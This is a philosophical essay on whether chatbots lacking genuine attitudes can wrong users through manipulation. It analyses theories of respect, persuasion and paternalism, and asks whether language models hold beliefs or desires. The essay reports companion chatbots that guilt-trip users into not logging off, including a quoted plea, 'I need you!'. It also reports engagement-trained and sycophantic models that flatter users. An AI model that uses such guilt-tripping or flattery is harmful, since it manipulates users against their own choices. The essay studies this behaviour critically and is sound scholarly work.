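# Can a system without genuine attitudes wrong a user through persuasion or manipulation?

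## What does it take to wrong someone, and why might a machine be unable to?

The ethics of influence concerns which ways of changing someone's mind are permissible. Some ways give the person grounds for complaint even when nothing bad comes of them. If a friend guilt-trips you into staying late at a party, you can object even if the party turned out to be fun. Philosophers would usually say the friend failed to respect you by making you feel guilty instead of leaving the decision to you.

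That explanation fits people well, but a growing share of this sort of influence now comes from chatbots. Disrespect seems to be an attitude that one mind has toward someone else, and many philosophers deny that chatbots have attitudes toward anyone. If they are right, it is hard to say whether a user who is guilt-tripped by a chatbot has a complaint against the chatbot, has one only against the company that runs it, or has just had bad luck with a product.

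### Wronging and harming

To wrong a person is to fail to treat them as one owes it to them to, which gives them a complaint of their own. Jonker (2020), in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, illustrates this with a promise to help Stephanie move house. A promiser who stays at home acts wrongly and also wrongs Stephanie, because he owed her the help. Philosophers call such an obligation a directed duty. Some directed duties hold between strangers. An arsonist who burns down Stephanie's house wrongs her even if they have never met. The direction of the duty also affects who can do what afterwards. Lewinsohn, in *‘I Didn’t Know It Was You’*, points out that moral and legal practice gives victims of wrongful conduct certain privileges, powers and entitlements. For example, a neighbour may disapprove of the man who broke his promise, but forgiving him is up to Stephanie.

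Harm is a setback to someone's interests, such as their health, money or peace of mind, and it can happen without anyone being wronged. Hail that flattens a crop harms the farmer, and a baker who opens a better shop across the street may ruin an older one, but neither case involves a wrong. A person can also wrong someone without harming them or being noticed. Someone who reads your diary and puts it back has wronged you, even if you are no worse off and never find out. Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, go further. On their view, a person who believes that others are inferior because of their race or sex wrongs them, even if he respects all their rights and keeps the opinion to himself. They also explain why it seems puzzling that a mere belief could do this, but the diary example doesn't depend on their view.

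The distinction between harming and wronging someone matters for chatbots because harm alone would not set them apart from other products. Ladders and medicines also harm people, and societies respond with testing, warnings and compensation, without supposing that the products themselves have obligations. To look for a wrong by the chatbot itself, we should consider cases where its influence does no harm.

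### What the other person's will has to do with it

Much of the current thinking about wronging goes back to Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), which starts from how much people care about each other's attitudes. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident while trying to help you or out of contempt, but the contempt will cause a resentment that the accident will not. Some injuries, such as deliberate rudeness, studied indifference and insult, leave hardly anything to resent besides the attitude. We resent these attitudes because we expect others to show us some good will, or at least no ill will or indifferent disregard. Philosophers now speak of the "quality of will" that an action displays. Marušić and White say that resentment is justified by the fact that someone gave too little weight to the harm he would cause, not by the harm itself.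 If he had no reason to expect any harm, lingering resentment seems out of place.

Strawson distinguishes two kinds of excuse. "He didn't mean to" and "He was pushed" give the injured person reason to drop her resentment over this one injury, because he never lacked the regard she could demand of him. "He's only a child" gives her reason to stop seeing him as someone whose conduct she could resent in the ordinary way. She moves from what Strawson calls the participant attitude, that of someone involved with another person and open to gratitude, resentment and forgiveness, toward the objective attitude, that of someone who sees the other as something to manage, treat or train. A person who takes the objective attitude can feel fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment. Strawson observes that you can talk and even negotiate with someone you see in a wholly objective way, but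 you can only pretend to reason with them.

People find it hard to maintain the objective attitude toward a chatbot, even though it seems at first to belong with lawnmowers in that category. In *Rage Against the Machine*, on the Blog of the APA, Elizabeth Cargile Williams describes feeling manipulated and used by LinkedIn's notifications, and holds that ChatGPT communicates good will, ill will or indifference even if none of these is present. Williams suggests a stance between Strawson's two, which allows some emotional appraisal of a machine but does not treat it as fully responsible. This would explain why anger at an app comes so naturally, but it would not give the angry user a complaint that the app has to answer, since Williams reserves the participant attitudes for those who can reason with us and contest the norms that bind both sides.

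### Regard and respect

Strawson says we demand regard, which is an attitude toward a person, such as respect, contempt, good will or ill will. Regard differs from propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is so, or wanting or intending it to be so. Someone might say that a chess program believes the opposing rook is undefended and wants to capture it, although philosophers dispute what it takes to have such states. Hardly anyone would say that the program looks down on its opponent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) suggests a reason for the difference. It says that an attitude of respect includes beliefs and judgments, but also feelings, ways of experiencing things, and motivation to act accordingly. So a chatbot might believe that a user is about to leave, and want her to stay, but have no regard for her, good or bad.

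The philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished appraisal respect, which is thinking well of someone's character or conduct, from recognition respect, which is giving some fact about them its proper weight in deciding how to act. Recognition respect matters most for influence, and the relevant fact is that a person is a rational agent, able to weigh reasons and make up her own mind. People have to earn appraisal respect, but on the usual view everyone has a claim to recognition respect, even from those who dislike them. Someone can fail to give it without any hostility, simply by treating a person as a thing to use.

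Failing to take account of someone's standing to decide for herself seems to be disrespectful only in something that could have taken account of it. A river that floods a woman's house does not disrespect her, although her standing plays no part in what the river does. So even if a chatbot has aims, and the user's standing plays no part in how it pursues them, that may not be enough for disrespect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the one who respects as typically a conscious rational being, able to recognise things, respond to them intentionally, and answer for failures of respect. A river does not fit that description. A chatbot is harder to classify, because it can produce a fluent paragraph on the user's right to decide for herself.

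Recognition respect for a rational agent favours rational persuasion, which means trying to change someone's mind by offering them reasons to weigh. Manipulation is influence that is neither force nor rational persuasion, although philosophers dispute its exact definition. In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall works from the Kantian idea that interfering with another person's agency is prima facie disrespectful, meaning disrespectful unless some further fact defeats the charge. Fully informed, rational consent can plausibly remove the disrespect altogether, but good consequences cannot. On Marshall's account, someone who lies to you for an excellent reason may have been justified but may still owe you an apology, and you would have some reasonable basis for resentment if you found out.

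### The goodbye case

Chatbots can come to guilt-trip people without anyone intending it, because of how companies train them. Developers first train a language model, the program behind the chatbot, to predict the next word across a vast body of text. They then collect judgments of its replies, often by asking people which reply is better, and use these to train a second program, the reward model, which scores replies. Further training makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring replies, so its behaviour depends on what the score measures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model for the companion app Chai. One version counted a reply as engaging if the user kept talking after it. The reward model picked the best of several candidate replies, without retraining the chatbot, and this approach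 lengthened the average conversation by up to 70%. If plaintive replies keep people talking, a reward model like this will give them higher scores.

Training does have side effects of this sort. An April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had judged each of its changes beneficial individually. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's later explanation that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

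Companion apps, which offer simulated friends and romantic partners, often earn more the longer people use them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six such apps, with a language model playing the user. They judged that 37% of the replies from five of the apps used a manipulative tactic, such as implying that the user was leaving too soon or would hurt the chatbot by going. The sixth app, which focuses on wellness, produced no such replies. One message they found was "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, reports similar behavior in a diary and interview study of 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions, which coaxed them into further conversation and claimed to need their care. Users can't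 see whether the company scripted such a line or training produced it, but the difference may matter a great deal in deciding who has wronged whom.

In a simplified exchange of this kind, a user tells her companion chatbot that she is logging off. The chatbot replies that it will be lonely without her, and she stays another twenty minutes. Suppose the twenty minutes do her no harm, because she had nothing else to do, she sleeps as well as usual, and the conversation is pleasant enough. The story can continue in three ways.

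- **Noticed.** She feels the tug of the reply, recognises it as pressure, and stays anyway. Nobody wrote the reply or foresaw it.
- **Unnoticed.** She never registers any pressure, and if someone asked her she would say that she felt like chatting a bit longer. Here too, nobody wrote or foresaw the reply.
- **Planned.** Staff at the company tried out several goodbyes, found that the lonely one kept users longest, and chose it for that reason.

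The planned version is the easiest to judge. People with attitudes of their own treated a user's decision to leave as an obstacle, and they wrong her even if she never learns of it, much as the diary reader does. In the unnoticed version, nobody planned the influence and she doesn't feel pushed, so any wrong would have to lie in the influence itself or in the system that exerts it. In the noticed version, she may well resent the reply, but her resentment could be mistaken. If she resented the man who trod on her hand, she would have reason to stop on learning that he had tripped. The same might be true once she learns that the lonely goodbye came from a training process that nobody aimed at her.

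### The puzzle as an argument

The case against a wrong by the chatbot has three premises.

1. Influence that does no harm wrongs its target only by showing disrespect.
2. Showing disrespect requires an attitude.
3. The system has none.

So the system does not wrong her.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and each premise has some support. Premise (1) draws on Strawson's observation that some injuries consist almost entirely in the attitude someone shows. If the user isn't harmed, it is not obvious what else they could complain about. Premise (2) draws on the idea that conduct needs the right motive to count as respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who disdains adults but is polite to her friend's parents as part of a scheme to get the car. She is manipulating them, and her good manners are not respect. This suggests, though it does not strictly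 entail, that bad manners need a bad attitude behind them to count as disrespect. In support of premise (3), *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2026) holds that current chatbots mimic human linguistic behaviour but lack the moral and rational capacities that genuine interpersonal respect requires.

The word "attitude" has to mean the same thing in (2) and (3). If (2) requires regard, a defender of (3) need only deny that the chatbot has any regard for the user, and can leave open whether it has beliefs and aims. If a propositional attitude is enough for (2), the defender must also deny that the chatbot has beliefs and aims, which is harder.

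Someone who thinks the user does have a complaint against the chatbot can deny (3) and hold that chatbots have attitudes toward their users, perhaps because ascribing such attitudes best explains what chatbots do.

Another option is to deny (2) and hold that conduct can be disrespectful with no attitude behind it. The encyclopedia allows that laws and institutions, such as slavery, can express disrespect. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (2022) extends the idea to voice assistants, on the ground that they perform enough social functions for people to see them as respectful or disrespectful. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024), in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, also centre their ethics for chatbots on respect, and point out that the same remark can be more or less tactless depending on the social situation.

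Anyone who denies (1) must hold that harmless influence can wrong people for reasons other than disrespect, for instance by infringing a right or bypassing their capacity to decide. *Relational Fault and Unforeseeable Victims* (Slavny, 2025) gives this view some support by arguing that one person can wrong another without being at fault in relation to them. But both alternatives Slavny presents concern victims harmed by a wrongful action, so neither applies to an unharmed user.

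Finally, one can accept the conclusion and attribute the wrong to the people who designed the system, trained it or profit from it. This works best for the planned version, where the company's staff chose the reply for its effect. In the noticed and unnoticed versions, nobody knew the reply was coming, so the fault would have to lie in what the company had earlier decided to reward or did not bother to check.

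## When does persuasion between people show disrespect?

Several philosophers argue that people can be disrespectful when trying to change someone's mind, even if they offer only true statements and sound arguments. They disagree about whether the fault lies in what the persuader thinks of the other person, in what the persuader does, or in how it affects the other person. Knowing where the fault lies helps us judge whether disrespect requires an attitude.

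### Treating someone as a user of reasons

Rini (2018), in *Abortion, Ultrasound, and Moral Persuasion*, explains why persuasion usually counts as respectful. In her example, Alana and Bradley have had poor service at a restaurant, and Bradley doesn't want to leave a tip. Alana could threaten him with a pistol under the table, which might get the waiter some money but wouldn't change Bradley's view. She could state her opinion and hope he goes along with it. Or she could point out that waiters earn very little without tips, and that the mistakes may have been the chef's. Rini calls only the last option persuasion, because it is the only one in which Alana tries to change Bradley's view by sincerely giving him reasons.

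Suppose Bradley miscounts his coins and leaves a decent tip by accident. The waiter gets as much as if Alana had persuaded him, but Alana hasn't got what she wanted, since Bradley still thinks it's right to leave nothing. She succeeds only if his reasoning changes his mind. Rini describes this as appealing to him as "a user of reasons", and says it shows him recognition respect. She thinks this respect should go both ways, so people are obliged to engage with sincere moral reasons others offer them, though not every time.

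Whether Alana is persuading Bradley depends on more than her words. Rini notes that people sometimes offer apparent reasons insincerely, and that much depends on the attitudes of those involved. If Alana went on about waiters' wages just to wear Bradley down, she would be pressuring him, even if she used the same sentences. So a system without attitudes could never persuade anyone in Rini's sense, or show the respect that persuasion shows. It wouldn't follow that the system shows disrespect, since a bus timetable also gives people accurate information without respecting them, and nobody has a complaint against it.

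### Beliefs that people have personal reasons to keep

Marshall argues that even sincere persuasion about politics is often prima facie disrespectful. His argument rests on two features that he thinks many political beliefs have.

Marshall says that a belief has *commanding personal value* if someone maintains it largely for personal reasons rather than reasons for thinking it true. He takes an example from Dan Kahan, who studies how group loyalties shape people's judgments of evidence. One person's opinion about climate change makes no difference to the climate, but she could lose friends she depends on if her community rejects that opinion. She therefore has a reason to keep the belief her community shares, whatever the evidence. Marshall counts many activities as maintaining a belief, including choosing what to pay attention to and whom to spend time with. Someone might form a belief on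 good evidence in a college class and later keep it for different reasons.

The other feature is a connection to *epistemic esteem*. A belief has this connection if the person who holds it, or people in her social circle, take it as a sign that she is good at finding and weighing evidence. Marshall suggests we can roughly measure the connection by how much an insult stings. He would mind hearing "you don't know what you're talking about" more in a conversation about Kant, whose work he interprets, than in one about baking.

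Marshall assumes, as an empirical matter, that political beliefs generally have these features. He cites a recent large replication of Kahan's work, which found that social identity robustly affects how people evaluate evidence. But he warns against relying too much on this literature, and accepts that personal reasons may often be too weak to be the main thing sustaining a belief. On epistemic esteem, he knows of no study that measures how people respond when others dismiss their political views. His argument is therefore strongest as a claim about whichever beliefs have both features, which could include some religious beliefs and would exclude many dry opinions about legislative procedure.

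He then distinguishes two kinds of respect. *Rationality respect* means engaging with others as fellow reasoners, which involves offering them reasons and being open to learning from theirs. *Agency respect* means not interfering with people's aims, including those they pursue through mental activity. The aims needn't be admirable. Someone might spend his weekends watching kitten videos and tell himself that he values their artistry, when he is really avoiding the housework. It would still be disrespectful to interrupt him without a good reason. Someone who keeps a belief to keep her friends is also pursuing a permissible aim, so agency respect gives others some reason to leave the belief alone.

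### Marshall's trilemma

Someone who tries to change a belief of this kind can ignore the personal reasons behind it, mention them openly, or take account of them without saying so. Marshall argues that all three are prima facie disrespectful.

Ignoring the personal reasons is *insensitive*. The persuader interferes with how someone keeps up her friendships or her self-image, and ignores what she would lose by changing her mind. She could perhaps find other friends, but Marshall doesn't think this is much of a defence. If you throw out the cardamom someone was about to add to his soup, you can't excuse yourself by saying that soup can taste good without it.

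Openly mentioning the reasons behind someone's belief is uncivil. Most people would feel insulted to hear that they worry about climate change mainly to fit in with their intellectual friends, and it might hurt more if it were true. The persuader could try to soften the remark by admitting that their own political beliefs have similar sources. But if they mean it, they may no longer be able to argue for those beliefs in good faith, and if they don't, they are being deceptive. Marshall thinks the best protection against incivility is a trusting relationship in which each person has helped the other with mistakes before.

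Silently taking account of the reasons is *manipulative*. Marshall's main example is a canvassing method that David Broockman and Joshua Kalla have studied. Canvassers ask voters to recall a time when others judged them for being different, and then to compare this with the experiences of transgender people. They listen without criticising. These conversations typically last ten minutes and can shift opinion by several percentage points for several months. Broockman and Kalla explain that people resist persuasion partly to protect their self-image, and that stories make them less critical.

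Marshall finds two problems with the method. The canvassers' manner is misleading because they seem open-minded about the topic when their goal is to change the voter's attitude. Their training also leads them to approach the voter as a psychological subject instead of a fellow reasoner. He holds that these features together are enough to make persuasion prima facie objectionably manipulative, though he doesn't claim that manipulation always needs both.

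Marshall makes an exception for unintended influence, which will be important for chatbots. Suppose someone argues with you sincerely over several days, and you gain a friend and feel flattered that they think you can follow a complex argument. The friendship and flattery may make you easier to persuade, but Marshall says the person hasn't done anything objectionable, because they didn't intend that effect.

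### Removing disrespect and outweighing it

Marshall distinguishes two kinds of fact that can defeat a charge of prima facie disrespect. An *undercutting* defeater, such as informed consent, removes some or all of the disrespect. A merely *rebutting* defeater, such as a good consequence, outweighs the disrespect but leaves it in place.

Marshall uses an example to show how hard it is to remove disrespect. Your cousin plans to drive his truck to a white supremacist convention and invites you to try to stop him. The only non-violent way is to hide his keys. He has in a sense consented to your interference, and his trip could contribute to serious wrongs, but Marshall doubts that this is clearly enough to justify hiding the keys. Even if it is, Marshall thinks you might owe your cousin an apology, which would make no sense if hiding them involved no disrespect.

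Consent removes more of the disrespect when people know what they are agreeing to. Marshall thinks the disrespect would disappear completely if two people had comparable training in persuasive storytelling and both gave informed consent to the use of any technique. A man who sits behind a sign inviting passers-by to change his mind about the moon landing has agreed to much less. He may not realise how much of his life depends on the belief, and a skilled persuader who takes apart his whole worldview while ignoring his distress can still be insensitive.

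Marshall also points out that informed consent to the most effective techniques is hard to get, since they rely on people not feeling judged or manipulated. A company that wanted its users' consent to a persuasive chatbot would face the same difficulty. It might defend the chatbot by arguing that it corrects false beliefs, but that benefit would at best outweigh the disrespect without removing it.

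### When good reasons are an insult

Marshall is concerned with beliefs that people have personal reasons to keep. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, is more concerned with decisions people should be able to make for themselves. In his main example, Claire has a month to choose between law school and graduate school in philosophy. Her father Peter wants her to choose law and doesn't trust her to think it through properly. That same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data and other evidence, and he isn't open to hearing that he is wrong.

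Tsai holds that Peter treats Claire paternalistically even though he only gives her reasons. He acts because he distrusts her ability to gather and weigh evidence about her own good, his behaviour conveys this distrust to her, and he intrudes on her thinking before she has had a chance to work things out. If a brochure in the post had given her the same evidence on the same evening, it might have intruded on her thinking just as much, but it wouldn't have come from someone who doubted her. So Tsai's account depends on both the effect of persuasion and the motive for it.

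Not everyone who thinks rational persuasion can be objectionable accepts this diagnosis. According to *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), rational persuasion is wrong when it goes against the other person's will. If Claire had asked her father not to discuss the decision that evening, this view could explain her complaint without appealing to his low opinion of her. Fox (2019) criticises accounts that identify paternalism by the paternalist's negative judgment of the other person, and *A Third Theory of Paternalism* compares paternalism to an insult, which is wrong because of what it expresses. The view based on Claire's will would be the easiest of these to apply to a chatbot, because users can tell a chatbot that they don't want advice.

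Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, objects to Tsai on different grounds, arguing that it can be insulting *not* to persuade someone. He imagines a professor, David, on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation. At a diner he meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. David considers showing her the evidence, but decides that she can't weigh it and says nothing. Galley argues that this is paternalistic because David has substituted his own judgment of her abilities for hers. In Galley's view, David should have assumed that she had made a mistake in her reasoning, such as relying on poor sources, that evidence might help her correct.

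Whether David acts paternalistically in this example depends entirely on his motive. Galley allows that David would have done nothing paternalistic if he had kept quiet because Rebecca was busy with six tables, or because he didn't feel confident enough to argue with a stranger, even though his behavior would have looked the same to her. Similarly, a chatbot that declines to discuss politics would insult the user on Galley's account only if it did so out of distrust of her reasoning. If a company has told it to avoid politics with everyone, it is hard to find distrust of any particular user.

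As for Peter, Galley points out that nobody would try to persuade someone whose judgment they trusted completely, so a little distrust can't be the problem. Peter goes wrong by distrusting Claire too much, burying her in evidence, and refusing to listen to her reasons. Galley develops the point about listening in reply to Terry Price, who argues that persuasion can lead people to defer to the persuader instead of deciding for themselves. He describes two versions of a mother, Agnes, who wants her daughter Olivia to become a vegan:

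- In one version, Agnes gives Olivia scientific evidence without expecting her to see why it supports veganism, and doesn't much care as long as Olivia ends up agreeing. Galley says this isn't really persuasion, since persuaders want the other person to appreciate their reasons.
- In the other version, Agnes wants Olivia to understand the reasons but won't listen to any counterarguments. Olivia still has to think for herself, so Galley denies that this takes away her autonomy. It does express what he calls an "authoritative air", because Agnes treats her daughter as able to receive reasons but not to give them.

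An authoritative air shows in a conversation, unlike David's silent distrust. We can check whether a chatbot takes up a user's objections without deciding whether it has a mind. But Galley borrows Marshall's idea of rationality respect, which includes being open to learning from the other person. A chatbot might fail to learn from a user whether it rebuts every objection or gives way to every one.

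### Can a belief alone wrong someone?

In David's case, the insult may lie in his silence or in his opinion of Rebecca. Marušić and White think that a mere belief can wrong someone, but they identify two problems for this view. First, a belief's being insulting isn't evidence that it's false, so the insult seems to be the wrong kind of reason to give the belief up. Second, if a belief is objectionable only when the evidence doesn't support it, the moral objection seems to add nothing to the ordinary complaint about poor reasoning.

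Marušić and White discuss a scene from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge has found a ring she gave her missing fiancé, and she shows it to his father, Herbert, as evidence that Ripley was involved. Herbert dismisses her suspicion as female intuition. Marušić and White compare him with a man who looks down on a woman called Betty and concludes, against the evidence, that her Rolex must be a fake. The man's contempt is offensive, but they doubt that his mistake about the watch also wrongs her. Herbert does wrong Marge, because she offered him a reason and he explained it away when he should have answered it. People who reason together are answerable to each other, and Herbert refuses to treat Marge as someone he could reason with.

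Sheintul (2024) objects to this kind of account in *Doxastic Wronging, Disrespectful Belief, & The Moral Over-Demandingness Objection*. A failure to recognise someone as a fellow reasoner may show that we arrived at a belief in the wrong way, she thinks, but it doesn't explain how the belief itself could wrong them. Her main target is Mark Schroeder, who holds that beliefs wrong people when they falsely diminish them. She describes a wife, Ava, whose husband Chris has cheated on her several times. Ava sees him in a café with an attractive woman but decides not to jump to conclusions. When a friend says she saw Chris flirting over dinner with a woman who fits the same description, Ava concludes that he is cheating again, but the woman is actually a potential client.

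Sheintul argues that Ava took as much care as she owed Chris, so it would be too demanding to say she wronged him. But her belief still disrespects him, because it is false and leads her to undervalue his loyalty. Ava may not strictly owe Chris an apology, although offering one might be the decent thing to do.

If Sheintul is right, showing that a chatbot wronged a user would require showing both that it had a disrespectful attitude and that it owed her something better. Marušić and White's view would make it easier to show that a disrespectful attitude wrongs someone, but it wouldn't settle whether an act can be disrespectful without such an attitude. Some acts might wrong people without any contempt, even if contempt can also wrong someone when nobody acts on it.

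### A chatbot argues about a wind farm

Imagine a user tells a chatbot that she opposes a wind farm planned near her town. Most of her friends are campaigning against it, and they think of her as the one who has read all the reports. The chatbot replies with accurate figures about noise, birds and electricity bills, but first remarks that anyone who follows the research as closely as she does will have seen them already. She hasn't, but she doesn't want to admit it, so she doesn't raise the doubts she normally would. By the end of the conversation she supports the wind farm. Suppose her new opinion is correct and her friends take it well, so she suffers no harm.

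Her old belief had both of Marshall's features, since it helped her fit in with her friends and she took pride in being well informed. We can ask what each part of his trilemma would require of the chatbot.

**Insensitivity.** If the chatbot gives her only the figures, without the flattering remark, it still ignores what the belief does for her. Marshall's charge is that such a persuader interferes with her aims without taking notice of them. This doesn't require ill will, and an attempt to change her mind would be insensitive even if it failed. He says a persuader is culpable only if they should have been able to know that the belief had personal value. A chatbot might meet this condition if the user had told it about her friends, but only if it is capable of knowing things. A leaflet with the same figures would also take no account of her friends, but nobody would call it insensitive. So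 insensitivity seems to require a persuader that could have taken notice of her aims, but not one that looks down on her.

**Incivility.** Suppose the chatbot tells her that she mainly opposes the wind farm because her friends do. Marshall objects to such remarks partly because the persuader expresses a low opinion of the other person's rationality. A chatbot with no view of her would have no such opinion to express, although the sentence would be just as rude. Marshall also objects to the effect, because he thinks an affront to someone's self-esteem can be so disruptive that it is itself a failure of agency respect, even if the person *merely* feels disrespected. A chatbot's remark could disrupt her in this way whatever lay behind it. The remark would also be harder to soften, because the chatbot has no friends to keep and so couldn't honestly say that it was in the same position.

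**Manipulation.** In the original conversation, the chatbot plays on her wish to seem well informed. The remark is misleading if the chatbot has no basis for thinking that she follows the research, whether or not it has attitudes. But Marshall also requires that the persuader's view of her as a psychological subject shape what they do, and such a view is an attitude. Under his exception for accidents, a polite neighbour who made the same remark without thinking about its effect wouldn't be manipulating her. If the chatbot flatters people only because training favoured replies that users liked, and it has no aim of lowering her guard, the exception seems to cover it too.

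This may still leave the chatbot open to another charge. If it didn't intentionally take account of her personal reasons, then it ignored them, which Marshall regards as insensitive. But Marshall defines persuasion as an activity that aims to change someone's beliefs through their appreciation of reasons, so a chatbot can face any of his three charges only if it has that aim, or something close enough to it.

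## Do chatbots have attitudes toward their users?

Marshall's charge of manipulation applies to the wind farm chatbot only if the chatbot had some aim in flattering the user. The goodbye case raises the same issue, because the argument's third premise denies that the system has any attitudes. Philosophers of mind disagree about what an attitude is, so they also disagree about whether a language model could have one. Most of the debate concerns propositional attitudes, such as wanting the user to stay, and much less concerns regard.

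### Looking for attitudes inside the model

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that attitudes are inner states. Believing that it is raining means having a state that represents rain and plays the right role in producing your behaviour. Wanting a user to stay would mean having a state that represents her staying and steers behaviour toward it. On this view, a chatbot's claim to be lonely is weak evidence of whether it is, and we have to examine its internal states.

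In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) test language models against five conditions philosophers have placed on representation. A system's internal states must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a process of selection.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without any description of the board or the rules. The researchers trained programs called probes to identify what was on each square from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. But a probe might have worked out the board from traces of the moves, so the researchers also edited the activations as if a piece had changed colour.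 The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which shows that it was using a representation of the board.

Goldstein and Levinstein point out that training selects for settings that reduce a model's errors, much as natural selection keeps useful traits. They see strong evidence that language models represent the world, but admit that some results suggest otherwise. For example, Othello-GPT may rely partly on thousands of separate rules of thumb.

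A chatbot could represent the fact that a user is about to log off without wanting her to stay. To show that it wants this, researchers would need to find a state inside it that represents the conversation continuing and that pushes replies in that direction across many users and wordings. Editing that state should then stop the chatbot from pleading with users to stay. Goldstein and Levinstein think this theory will eventually be easier to test than its rivals, because researchers can inspect everything that happens inside a language model.

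The researchers would also have to examine the right component or combination of components. In the Chai system, for example, the language model generated candidate replies and the reward model chose between them. The language model might have produced both a lonely goodbye and a cheerful one without preferring either. If anything in that system wanted the user to stay, it was the combination of the two programs.

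### Reading attitudes off behaviour

Other philosophers think that whether a system has attitudes depends on how it behaves. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were true. Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them is the best way to explain its behaviour. Davidson asked how someone could work out what an unfamiliar speaker believes, wants and means from only her behaviour and utterances, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

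*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a recent definition by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. Under this definition, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. The definition doesn't mention consciousness or any particular kind of inner state.

This makes it easy for a system to have attitudes. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some versions of interpretationism might ascribe beliefs and desires to thermometers. Interpretationists can avoid this by requiring a system to meet background conditions before its interpretability counts. But *AI Wellbeing* concludes that every viable version of these two theories ascribes beliefs and desires to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act.

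Beliefs and desires are also linked. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who says that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. So a companion chatbot wants a user to stay only if it tends to do what would keep her there if its beliefs about her were true. A single plea doesn't show this, because the chatbot may just be continuing a familiar kind of scene. The evidence would be better if the chatbot tried a question when pleading failed, and did neither when the user was only going to fetch a glass of water. The companion apps that De Freitas and his co-authors studied used a variety of tactics, but most farewells drew no manipulative reply, which is a little surprising if the chatbots had a steady desire to keep people talking.

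Goldstein and Levinstein consider two objections to interpreting language models in this way. The first is that models only produce text, so there isn't much they can do. They reply that a human whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires. In the goodbye case, the chatbot can influence the user through text alone.

They take the second objection more seriously. Slight changes in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently, and it's hard to see such a system as pursuing one goal by many means. One reply is that each session produces a separate agent with its own desires, so a model might want to win at chess today and have had no interest in chess yesterday. If so, the companion that pleads with the user tonight isn't the one she talked to last week, and can't have grown attached to her since. The other reply is that a stable goal, such as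 pleasing the user, lies behind the varied outputs. That would explain flattery well, but it fits the goodbye case less well, because guilt rarely pleases someone who is trying to leave. A goal of keeping her engaged would fit better.

There is some evidence of stability. A welfare assessment by Anthropic, quoted by the philosophy news site Daily Nous (2025), found that its chatbot Claude had consistent behavioural preferences. In several kinds of experiment, Claude avoided activities that could contribute to real-world harm and preferred helpful, creative and philosophical conversations. Goldstein and Levinstein also point to coding agents, which break a large task into smaller ones, write out a plan and revise it when a test fails. But they note that such agents take their goals from the user's instructions, and that the agents they discuss start each session without memories of the last.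 They leave open whether language models have desires.

### Testing for a belief

Smolin and Wilder tested one part of the interpretationist claim: if a model believes something to a certain degree, the same degree of belief should show up in its answers to many different questions. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which one player is secretly the villain, and social science experiments with results to predict. They used 16 prompts for each case. In some, they asked how likely something was, such as the patient having the disease. In others, they asked for a decision, such as whether to order a test or accept a bet at certain odds.

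They then inferred one number for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method also worked on kinds of decisions and whole subject areas it hadn't been fitted to. Weaker models did much worse. Framing also affected their answers more. For instance, they required more certainty when a decision was presented as a bet, even though the stakes were equivalent.

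Another experiment bears on whether each session produces a separate agent. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case from scratch several times, and asked for many probability estimates after each run of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates depended on which run came before. So copies of one model can come to hold different beliefs about the same case, although they usually start from similar ones.

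This is good evidence that strong models are interpretable as having beliefs about yes-or-no matters of fact, but it doesn't extend to desires, and none of the questions concerned the person asking. Smolin and Wilder also accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that these are real beliefs. But they have shown how a test for desires might work. If a chatbot wants its users to stay, a single estimate of how strongly it wants this should predict how it responds to a farewell, to a request for a reminder to log off, and to a question about how long people should spend on the app.

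### Can a chatbot mean that it will be lonely?

A photocopier can print "I will be lonely without you" without wanting anything, and the same may be true of a chatbot. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop this idea from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's work and call it bibliotechnism. On this view, language models are technologies for passing on what people have written, like libraries, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Their text has only derivative meaning, which comes from the people who wrote the original text. If a page of a Shakespeare biography blows into a malfunctioning photocopier, the copies still refer to Shakespeare because the biographer was writing about him.

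Chatbots write sentences nobody has written before, which is the obvious problem for bibliotechnists, but Lederman and Mahowald think they can deal with it. They imagine a simple program that replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another from its data, such as Plato. The result is false but meaningful, because the name traces back to people who used it and the program reliably preserves the form of the original sentence. A language model could do something similar with subtler features of human writing. The lonely goodbye is an easy case, since people have written many sad farewells for a model to draw on.

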